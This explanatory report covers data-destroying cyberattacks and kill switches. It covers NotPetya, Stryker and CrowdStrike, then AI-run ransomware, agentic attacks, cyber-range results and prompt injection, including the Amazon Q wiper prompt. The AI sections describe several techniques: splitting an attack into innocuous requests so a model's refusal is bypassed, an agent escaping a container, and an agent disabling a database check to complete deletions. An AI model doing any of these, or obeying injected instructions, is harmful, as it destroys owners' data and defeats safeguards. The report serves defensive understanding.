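# Data-destroying cyberattacks involving AI, and what kill switches and emergency shutdowns can do about them

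## What are wipers and ransomware, and how does one attack reach thousands of machines?

A wiper is malicious software (malware) designed to permanently destroy data. Ransomware is malware that makes data unreadable by encrypting it and demands payment for the key. Criminals use ransomware to make money, while the groups behind the best-known wipers have mostly worked for states that wanted to damage an adversary. Either kind is a nuisance on one computer, but on forty thousand at once it can stop a company from making or shipping anything for weeks.

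Artificial intelligence (AI) adds new ways for such an event to begin. An attacker can have an AI system run part or all of the attack, or plant text that leads someone else's AI system to delete files. An AI system can also delete data by mistake, without an attacker. In each case, somebody has to stop the damage once it has started. One possible means is a kill switch, which is any mechanism that lets one action stop a piece of malware or an AI system everywhere it depends on that mechanism. Blunter means include disconnecting the affected network from others and, in the extreme case, shutting down whole data centres.

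How well kill switches and emergency shutdowns work depends on how the damage spreads and how quickly. Two attacks and one accident between 2017 and 2026 illustrate both. As far as investigators have reported, none involved AI.

### Encryption, and what happens when the key is lost

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is a long number, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Ransomware typically uses two kinds of key. It encrypts the files themselves with a symmetric key, which means the same number locks and unlocks them. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for an ordinary laptop to encrypt years of documents in minutes. Guessing the key is practically impossible. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a billion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would need roughly eleven billion years to try them all.

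The symmetric key has to be on the victim's machine while the encryption runs, and if it stayed there, the victim could recover everything without paying. The malware therefore carries a second key, the public half of a matched pair. Only the private half, which the attacker keeps, can decrypt what the public half encrypts. The malware encrypts the symmetric key with the public key, keeps the encrypted copy and erases the original. Public-key encryption would be much too slow for a whole disk, but it is practical for a 128-bit key, which is only 16 bytes long. A victim who pays sends the attacker the encrypted copy, or an identification number that lets the attacker find it, and should get the working key in return.

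The victim can then decrypt the files only by recovering the symmetric key. If a bug overwrites the encrypted copy of that key, or the attacker loses the private key that decrypts it, the ransomware has become a wiper, whether or not anyone intended it, and the files can be restored only from backups.

The attackers behind NotPetya, the malware in the most expensive case described here, probably could not have unlocked the files of victims who paid. NotPetya encrypted files with a 128-bit key and showed each victim a unique identification number, as ransomware would. Analysts at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) examined a sample for the alert *Petya Ransomware* (2017) and found no evidence that the number was related to the key. The malware encrypted the master file table, the index in which Windows records where each file lies on the disk, and left the machine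 unusable. The email provider also closed the address to which victims were supposed to send proof of payment.

CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, judged that money was probably not the main aim of NotPetya, because the attack focused on Ukraine and also wiped disks. The US government later attributed it to the Russian military. A ransom note is useful even to an attacker who wants only destruction, because it points suspicion at criminals and may keep victims busy deciding whether to pay. NotPetya also displayed a fake disk-repair screen after restarting a computer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) interprets this screen as a way to give the malware time to spread and encrypt data before anyone responded.

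### Three routes to scale

Malware on one machine can reach thousands in three main ways. The first is to copy itself from one system to the next without a person's help, and malware that does this is called a worm. A worm needs a way into each new machine, usually a software flaw that many machines share or a stolen username and password that many machines accept.

Attackers can also break into a software supplier and hide their code in an update. Customers then install it themselves, because they trust the supplier and because security guides recommend installing updates promptly.

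The remaining route is through the management plane, a central system that administrators in large organisations use to configure, update or erase many computers at once. An intruder who gains control of it can use its existing erase function, without having to spread anything from machine to machine.

### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya spread through a poisoned software update and by copying itself. The update came from the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. According to CISA, the attackers had a backdoor in the company's development environment as early as 14 April 2017. Customers could download the infected update starting on 22 June, and the malware lay dormant in their networks until 27 June.

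Then it spread by itself. It collected the credentials of people who had logged in to an infected computer and used them, together with Windows' own administration tools, to get into neighbouring machines. According to CISA, this was its most effective method in most cases. Where that failed, it could exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing that the WannaCry worm had also used in May. Microsoft had published a fix on 14 March, more than three months before this attack, but a fully patched computer was still at risk if it shared a network with an infected one and accepted the same administrator's password.

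MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), from a body that shares threat information among US state and local governments, reported that NotPetya copied itself through internal networks and the private links between large companies and their business partners, but was not thought to travel across the open internet. Ukrainian organisations accounted for 75 percent of the reported infections. A foreign company could be exposed through a single office or partner that had M.E.Doc installed, and the malware reached at least 65 countries that way.

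Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had such an office. Idaho National Laboratory reconstructed the attack from public accounts. A server in the Ukrainian office received the update on 22 June. On 26 June an administrator logged in to the server, giving the malware credentials that worked elsewhere in the company. The attack began at around 5 a.m. US Eastern time the next day. The malware spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with their cranes and gates. Maersk's staff and a local security firm needed three days to work out how the malware operated, too late to interrupt it.

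Craig Williams of Cisco's security research group Talos called NotPetya the fastest-spreading malware his team had seen. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," he told *Wired*, according to InsideHook.

Maersk had backups of nearly all its servers, between three and seven days old, but none of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the map of the network and control what each user can open. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which continually copied their data to one another so that each served as a backup for the rest, according to a passage from *Wired* reproduced in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). That arrangement protects well against the failure of one server or one building, but not against malware that destroys all the controllers in the same hour. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts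 that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the site offline before the malware could reach it. Nobody at Maersk had been able to isolate the rest of the network in time.

Accounts of Maersk's rebuilding differ somewhat. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the company replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, restoring global applications after 13 days and the remaining systems several weeks later. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said it reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. The two accounts are similar in scale, and the ten days probably refer to the time needed to get the business running again. Snabe said a rebuild of that size would normally take at least six months. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that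 shipping volume fell only 20 percent while the company worked essentially without IT.

Maersk first expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, which it attributed to business interruption. Its former chief technology and information officer later put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for recovery. The usual estimate of worldwide losses is $10 billion, but this is rougher because it combines losses that companies calculated in different ways or never published.

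### The Stryker device wipe, 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Stryker's own management software to erase tens of thousands of the company's devices. Stryker is a medical technology company in Michigan with about 56,000 employees. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the same day, citing an anonymous source, that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets an IT department control laptops and phones wherever they are. Intune includes a remote wipe command, which is useful when a device is lost.

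A few days later the news site BleepingComputer added details from its own source, and *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises them. The attackers took over an administrator's account, used it to create a new account with the highest level of privilege, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, or more than 400 a minute.

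Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and forced offices in 79 countries to close. Stryker's website listed staff in only 61 countries, so at least the number of countries was inflated. The company's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, and he also mentioned phones (Stryker, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). His figure and the 80,000 can both be right if phones and other devices make up the difference. An unnamed employee told the *Irish Examiner* that staff with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost the contents of those phones too. The Justice Department has since tied the website on which Handala claimed the attack to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

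Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware. The company revised this on 23 March, after investigators found a malicious file that the intruder had used to run commands and hide activity. The file could not spread inside or outside Stryker's network. If the account of the Intune command is right, a legitimate function did the erasing, so the case falls outside the strict definition of a wiper even though the result was the same. Antivirus software would also have had little to detect during the erasing, because a wipe command from an administrator's account looks like routine administration.

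Stryker's connected medical products kept working. Several ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, or on the hospitals' own equipment, and did not depend on the company's office systems. But Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks, and it told customers that shipping delays had postponed some operations involving personalised implants. Its manufacturing was fully running again in the week of 1 April.

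The financial harm looks more like delay than permanent loss. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive put first-quarter sales about $317 million below market expectations. But the company kept its forecast for the year, and Becker's Spine Review reported in *Stryker’s net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B* that sales grew in the following quarter.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before any device wipe or similarly drastic change. Unlike a kill switch, this protection acts before the first machine is lost. Its strength depends on the second account being separate from the first, because an intruder who can create new administrators may be able to supply the second approval too. CISA therefore paired the advice with stronger login checks and tighter limits on what each administrator may do.

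### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

An accident can also reach thousands of machines. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program called the Falcon sensor, which runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers and watches for intrusions. The company frequently sends the sensor small configuration files to keep up with new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty file that crashed the computers that loaded it.

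The Hacker News (2024), citing CrowdStrike's own analysis, attributes the crash mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs, with 21 in one component and a different number in another. The sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of its data, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but a flaw in that program let the file through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected Windows machines, as Techzine's *CrowdStrike licks its wounds after catastrophic update* reported. If all of them received the file in that window, the average was over 100,000 machines a minute, far faster than anything in the Stryker case. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected.

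The withdrawal was close to an ideal kill switch. The company controlled the only source of the fault, recognised it within an hour and a half and shut it off everywhere with one action. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file. As TechTarget notes, it came too late for those that had, because a machine that crashes on starting cannot easily download the correction. Some customers recovered within hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update.

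Recovery took days, rather than the weeks Maersk needed, mainly because the outage left the data on the disks intact. An attacker would not necessarily have been able to erase 8.5 million disks through the same channel, because it carried configuration files, and a file that can crash a computer can't always make it run an intruder's commands. But the outage shows that one supplier can reach millions of machines in hundreds of organisations in little more than an hour. The machines accept files because they trust the supplier, so a faulty or hostile file can spread the same way as a good one.

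### Where AI comes in

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions match a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The text a model receives is called its prompt. Computer code and the commands administrators type are also text, so a model that writes well can also write programs and operate a computer.

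Inference means running a model after it has been trained to get an answer. Each answer takes new computation, which for the largest models happens on specialised chips in data centres, often far from the user. In an emergency, whoever controls those chips can stop the model from producing anything more, but commands it has already sent to other machines will continue to run.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or call other services. It works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next action. An agent can do only what its tools and accounts permit. One that can only read a calendar can't damage a company's servers, but one with an administrator's account could in principle do whatever that administrator could.

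Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, which they can withdraw from a customer at any time. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can run it on their own hardware. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall or switch off those copies.

AI can set off a destructive event in three ways, which differ in what could stop them. In the simplest, an attacker intends the damage and uses AI for labour, speed or skill. Cutting off the model may halt the attack if an agent is directing it as it happens, but not if the model only helped write a worm beforehand, because the worm doesn't need the model to copy itself. NotPetya, for example, spread across Maersk's network in seven minutes using ordinary code.

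A malicious prompt can make someone else's AI agent destroy data. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker may have no access to the victim's systems, but the agent does, and it deletes the data using permissions its owner granted for other purposes. This closely resembles the Stryker case, because in both the damaging command comes from a legitimate account.

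In a malfunction, nobody intends any harm. An AI agent assigned to delete old files may misjudge which ones are old or mistake a live database for a test copy. The closest precedent in ordinary software is CrowdStrike's faulty file. There is no intruder to expel, and the system's owner can usually stop the malfunction without anyone else's cooperation if someone notices it.

How far the damage goes depends on the route, and has little to do with which of these sets off the event. An agent that can write to only one folder can destroy at most that folder, whether an attacker directs it or it makes a mistake. The same agent with control of a management plane could send a wipe command to every enrolled device, as the intruders at Stryker did in three hours.

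## How much of a ransomware attack can AI carry out by itself?

An attacker can use an AI system for anything from writing one small script to carrying out nearly the whole attack. Besides encrypting data, someone has to choose a victim, break in, find the valuable data and reach the machines that hold it. An attacker who wants to be paid should also be able to restore the data. Researchers and security companies have seen AI systems do most of these steps, but people still supplied important parts of the real attacks that did damage.

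### Ransomware that writes its own code

In August 2025, researchers at New York University described a ransomware program that contained almost none of the usual malicious code. Instead, it carries instructions in English and sends them during the attack to a language model, which writes the code (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025, *Ransomware 3.0*). Other security researchers had first encountered the program under the name PromptLock.

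The attack has four stages. The program first prompts the model for code that collects basic facts about the machine and lists its files. The model then picks out the files that look sensitive. It chooses whether to copy those files to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them, and writes the code to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note that mentions the victim's files. After each piece of code runs, the program has the model check whether it worked and write a corrected version if it didn't.

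The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The targets were a Windows personal computer, a company server running Linux, and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each machine held a few hundred files, ten of them sensitive, and they prepared ten different sets of files for each type of machine.

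| Result | 120 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files found, all machines | 69% | 63% |
| Runs that read out the contents of sensitive files | 10–40%, depending on the machine | 90–100% |
| Runs that copied files from the personal computer | 70% | 50% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 90% | 80% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 100% | 90% |
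| Encryption code that followed the chosen method correctly | Every case | 1 of 8 cases |

The larger model did badly at reading files because it often refused on privacy grounds, but it then wrote the code to encrypt the same files. The researchers had split the attack into separate requests, each worded like an ordinary programming task, so the model was never given the whole plan. A refusal at one stage only made the ransom note less personal. In one closely monitored run, the larger model found nine of the ten sensitive files on the server and began encrypting them about 75 seconds after the program started.

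Both models almost always chose to copy files from the personal computer, encrypt those on the server and destroy those on the controller. On the controller, the program acted as a wiper, and the model had chosen this itself from a list of three options.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 at the prices for GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model. They argue that this could make small victims worth attacking, because a criminal group would no longer have to pay skilled people for each intrusion.

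But the $0.70 doesn't include the cost of breaking in. Every test began on a machine that was already running the program. The program could not gain higher privileges, hide from security software or move to another computer. People had also fixed the order of the stages, written the prompts and given the model an outline of the encryption method. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do the last part of an attack on one machine, within a plan that people have made. It provides little evidence about whether a model could carry out the earlier parts.

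### JADEPUFFER

The first reported case of an AI agent doing much more of the work came in late June 2026. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes it in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

The agent first broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. A flaw in Langflow let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. A fix had been available since April 2025, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, but nobody had installed it on this server.

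Once inside, the agent searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI and cloud services. It copied Langflow's database, scanned the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The main target was another machine, a production database server reachable from the internet. This server also ran Nacos, a program from the Chinese company Alibaba that stores the settings other programs need to work together. The agent logged in with the password for the database's most powerful account. It then tried several ways of taking over Nacos, including adding its own administrator account.

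The best-known detail of the case comes from that attempt, when the agent sent a working fix 31 seconds after its login failed. Nacos stores a scrambled version of each password, and the agent had probably stored a blank by mistake. The login failed at 19:34:36 UTC. Twelve seconds later, the agent tried a default password and prepared a simpler one of its own. At 19:35:07, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account, scrambled the new password in a different way and created the account again. The next login, 11 seconds later, worked.

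The agent then spent about eight minutes looking for a way to get from the database into the machine it ran on. After that, it encrypted 1,342 Nacos configuration records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. Finally, it deleted whole databases. When one deletion failed because other data depended on that database, the agent switched off the check that was blocking it and tried again. Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code in the whole operation.

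The victim could not have recovered the records by paying. According to Clark, the agent's code generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it to the attacker.

Even a ransom payment might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin developer documentation, so it appears many times in the text used to train language models. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and every deposit has been transferred out. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a ransom would have gone to a stranger. Or the attacker may control the address and have given it to the agent. Clark could not see the agent's instructions and leaves the question open.

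### The return with ENCFORGE

The attacker appears to have returned to the same Langflow server in July with better tools. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware program called ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 file types, many of which hold AI model weights, training data or the indexes that AI applications search. The main reason to think it was the same attacker is that ENCFORGE gave victims the same email address as the June ransom note.

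Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. A company that keeps its training data on the same machine as the model would have to reconstruct the data first. These costs apply only to a company without a usable backup, and model files, though large, can be copied like any others.

ENCFORGE was a finished program, so the agent's task was to deliver it. The agent tried to download the program but failed. Langflow was running in a container, a partly isolated environment that normally separates a program from the rest of the machine. The agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts and, in about five and a half minutes, found a way to run commands outside the container.

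It is less clear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The last script was supposed to start the encryption and then count the encrypted files, but Clark gives no count. The script was also supposed to copy ENCFORGE from where the failed download should have put it, and Clark doesn't explain how the program got there. The security company NCC Group goes further than Clark and says the agent did run ENCFORGE on the host machine, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026).

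The Langflow server may have been a decoy that Sysdig used to record attackers. Clark never says so, but he mentions text "planted" for the agent to read and a "jail" where the agent saved a stolen file. The attacker also returned to a server with the same unfixed flaw after Sysdig had published its findings, which again suggests a decoy. If the server was a decoy, ENCFORGE probably did not reach any real company's models in this attack.

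### How extortion becomes destruction by mistake

Because the key was lost, the June attack was in practice a wiper rather than ransomware. According to Campus Technology, NCC Group could not tell whether this was deliberate and suggested that the attack might have been a trial run rather than an attempt to make money.

A mistake seems more likely. The attacker asked for money in the note, and ENCFORGE later encrypted its keys so that the attacker could recover them, which suggests the attacker wanted a key to sell. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Sysdig had publicly pointed out the lost key by then, and the attacker could have fixed the problem after reading about it.

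An agent can easily miss errors of this kind. When a login fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again. When it loses a key, it gets no error message, and every check it is likely to run gives the right result because the files are encrypted and the ransom note is in place. The mistake shows only when a victim pays and asks for the data back, unless a person has already tested decryption on a spare machine. An established ransomware group has a reason to run this test, because victims are less willing to pay a group that can't restore their files.

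The New York experiment produced similar errors. In seven of the eight cases where the smaller model's encryption code ran, the code didn't follow the specified method. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to match, but that in rare cases the data might be impossible to recover. The security company ZeroFox also judged in 2026 that code produced by autonomous agents was unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that don't work.

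In JADEPUFFER's case, keeping the key would have saved only the configuration records, because the agent also deleted entire databases. Before deleting them, it noted in its code that it had already copied them to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had.

### Was a person in charge?

Clark told CyberScoop that a person chose the victim, started the operation and set up the servers behind it (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). Sysdig's claim that a model drove the attack "end-to-end" is therefore too strong if it means the whole crime.

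A person probably supplied the database password too. Sysdig did not see the agent find it on the victim's systems, and Clark's report calls its origin unknown. CyberScoop infers that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a human found the initial credentials. This was a large contribution, because it meant the agent did not have to break into the database.

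The claim is much stronger if it is only that an AI wrote the commands. The code was full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which language models routinely add but people rarely write for commands they will use once. The agent also responded to ordinary sentences placed on the target system. It read an error, found its cause and wrote 15 lines of correct code in 31 seconds, which few people could do.

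A person may still have watched the agent and typed an occasional instruction. Sysdig saw the commands as they arrived but not the conversation that produced them. The 31-second correction shows that nobody was writing code by hand at that moment, but it doesn't show whether a person or the agent decided, minutes later, to start deleting databases.

The evidence also comes from one company. Brandefense (2026), another security firm, noted in September that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the attack. The Decoder points out that Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. Clark published timestamps and much of the code, so other specialists can check his reasoning, but they can't check what happened to the victim.

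Sysdig has not named the model either. Researchers at Microsoft suspect it was an open-weight model, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*. If they are right, no AI company could have stopped the attack by closing an account.

### Two investigations by Unit 42

Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated two other cases in 2026. The attacker made the important decisions in one and left nearly all of them to an AI agent in the other.

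Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how an attacker broke into a large company as part of a ransomware attack. The attacker set the objectives and made the main decisions, but left the individual steps to several AI agents, which changed their plans as they went and passed notes to one another in text files. The agents mapped the network, searched the company's code for passwords, took over the system that stored its administrative credentials, and used the company's own AI services to continue the attack. This took less than ten hours, while Unit 42 would expect human teams to need about two weeks. The agents also produced an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

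The company's rules on changing protected code did stop the agents from hiding a backdoor in the files that define its cloud systems. Unit 42 doesn't describe any data being encrypted, so the case is evidence of how fast agents can gain control of a network, rather than how well they can destroy what is on it. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker talked about using advanced AI models, and investigators also found traces of such use.

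In the other case, a Chinese-speaking attacker used the messaging service Telegram to instruct an agent running DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Unit 42 recovered the log of a 7 May session and found no human instructions after the initial task. The agent located 84 Langflow servers and found one with a suitable flaw, but could not get in because of how its owner had configured it. The agent then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, partly because many organisations used it.

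The agent chose its own targets but had not broken into any of them by the end of the log. A search found 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, tested roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed an upload form that was open to anyone, and the forms it found all required a login. More than 50 further targets had no open form either.

The same attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. In response to a Telegram command, the agent also exposed the attacker's whole home directory to the internet, including access keys for online services, target lists and the agent's own logs. This allowed Unit 42 to read the files.

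Unit 42 concludes that the agent narrowly failed, because servers with weaker settings would have let it in. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a centre that helps Texas colleges with security, uses the case to argue for requiring a login on every system that faces the internet. Both points are reasonable, because an agent that can test thousands of systems with little effort will eventually reach one whose owner has been careless, even if it fails on nearly all the others.

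The two cases suggest that in 2026 attackers got more from AI agents by making the main decisions themselves than by leaving the agents to find their own victims. They can't show that human direction caused the different results, since the attackers, models and targets also differed.

### The UK's simulated network attack

Criminal cases leave a lot unknown, including how often an agent failed before it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can measure this directly because it builds the target itself. Its test network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on this network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder explains that the agent starts with no passwords and has to steal them, move from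 machine to machine and reach a protected database.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

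With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, three times in ten, which no model had done before. These results come from spring 2026, so they probably understate what newer models can do.

Open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, got about as far through the network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Across all its cyber tests, AISI put the gap at four to seven months. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match the April result between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models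 will make the same jump that closed models recently made.

An attacker could run these models for little money. A test run using the maximum of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run with an open-weight model cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Nobody is watching it, it has no defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. AISI also put the weaknesses there on purpose, so a route to the database always exists. An agent that quickly tries hundreds of things can do well here, but in a real company someone might notice and disconnect it after a few steps. The test may be fairly realistic for companies that have no one watching at night.

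The attack also stops at the database. AISI doesn't ask the agent to encrypt or delete the data there, though that is usually the easier part. In the New York tests, the program destroyed its target files in 95 percent of the runs that required it. JADEPUFFER's agent needed only a few commands to delete whole databases once it had the password.

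## How could a malicious prompt make other people's AI agents delete data, and spread between them?

The AI agents in the Sysdig and Unit 42 cases worked for the attackers, who still had to find a way into each victim's systems. With prompt injection, an attacker can use an agent that is already inside the victim's systems.

### Why a model can follow the wrong instructions

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an email. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one text, and the model computes its answer from all of it. If the email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, that sentence can affect the answer just as the user's request does. The software can add labels marking the email as outside material, but the labels are part of the same text. Training makes the model give some parts of the text more weight than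 others, but the model sometimes weights them incorrectly.

Older software had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI systems that trade on financial markets, argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because it lies in instruction following, the feature that makes agents useful. A blanket rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work well either, because users often want an agent to follow them, for example when they ask it to work through a to-do list.

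Developers can make the error rarer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes formats meant to separate instructions from data, and training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over outside text. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences by adapting to them, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

A prompt injection that makes a text-only model write a misleading summary can make a model with tools delete a folder.

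### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, an intruder put an instruction to destroy data into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division.

The extension's code is public on GitHub, where developers store code and propose changes to each other's projects. The intruder claimed to have submitted a change on 13 July and then received administrator credentials "on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS's own account, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), attributes the breach to an access token in its build system that had wider permissions than it needed. The token let the intruder add code to the project,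 and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

The added code contained very little that could destroy anything by itself. It started Amazon's command-line version of Q and gave it a prompt asking for commands that would wipe the computer and the owner's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The victim's own AI agent would have done the deleting, with whatever access it had.

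SC Media reported that developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. That figure covers every version, and AWS's bulletin gives no count for the bad one, 1.84.0. Far fewer computers probably received it, since some people had presumably stopped using the extension and others would not have updated within those few days.

AWS found no damage and said the malicious code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error. Even without that error, the attack would have worked only if the command-line tool was present and the model obeyed an openly destructive request. 404 Media, which broke the story, judged the risk of wiped computers to be low. The intruder told the outlet that they could have done far more harm with their access. BeyondMachines reports that the intruder wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", so the error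 may have been deliberate.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and stopped distributing 1.84.0. Like CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its faulty file, these steps protected only people who had not yet installed the bad version, so AWS also asked customers to remove existing copies, including those modified by other developers. It first publicly acknowledged the incident on 23 July, six days after releasing 1.84.0. Critics of the delay included McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

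The Amazon Q prompt travelled in a software update, as NotPetya did, and could not pass from one agent to another. The attacker also needed access to the supplier, which is unusual. Three months later, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged flaws that attackers could exploit without such access. If a user with an open chat session had the assistant look at a malicious file, the assistant could run some commands without the user's confirmation. In some cases, the attacker could hide the instructions in invisible characters.

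### What a prompt needs in order to spread

An agent can pass on a malicious prompt if it reads text from people its owner has no reason to trust and can write somewhere that other agents read. An email assistant does both whenever it drafts replies. To destroy important data, an agent also needs permission to delete it.

The same agent doesn't have to meet all three conditions. An assistant that can't delete anything may still forward the text to one that can. Deleting can even hinder spreading, because an agent that immediately wipes its own machine sends nothing further. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* found that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, although owners tend to think of reading as harmless and traditional security models assume that writing is more dangerous.

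Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new agents each compromised agent reaches, on average, before someone cleans it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. In the simplest models, an outbreak dies out when R is below one and grows when R is above one. The table starts with 10 compromised agents, and in each round the newly compromised agents each reach R others.

| R | New agents in round 1 | In round 5 | In round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
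|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 69 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 76 | 577 | 1,710 |
| 2 | 20 | 320 | 10,240 | 20,470 |

The fractions are averages over many possible outbreaks. With an R of 0.9, the outbreak stops at about 100 agents, while with an R of 2 it continues until it starts to run out of agents it can compromise.

R is roughly the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts per round, multiplied by the chance that each contact succeeds and by the number of rounds before someone cleans the agent. With two new contacts a round and a 40 percent chance of success, R is 0.8 if owners clean an agent after one round and 4 if they take five rounds. A defence can lower any of these numbers, and it doesn't have to bring any of them to zero.

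Stopping an outbreak doesn't require protecting every agent. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how large-scale patterns arise from many small interactions, gives the share that must be immune as 1 − 1/R, which is half of all agents if R is 2 and three quarters if R is 4. The formula assumes that all agents have similar contacts. If a few agents have very many contacts, an outbreak can take hold even when the average agent passes the text on only rarely.

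### Tests with agents that message each other

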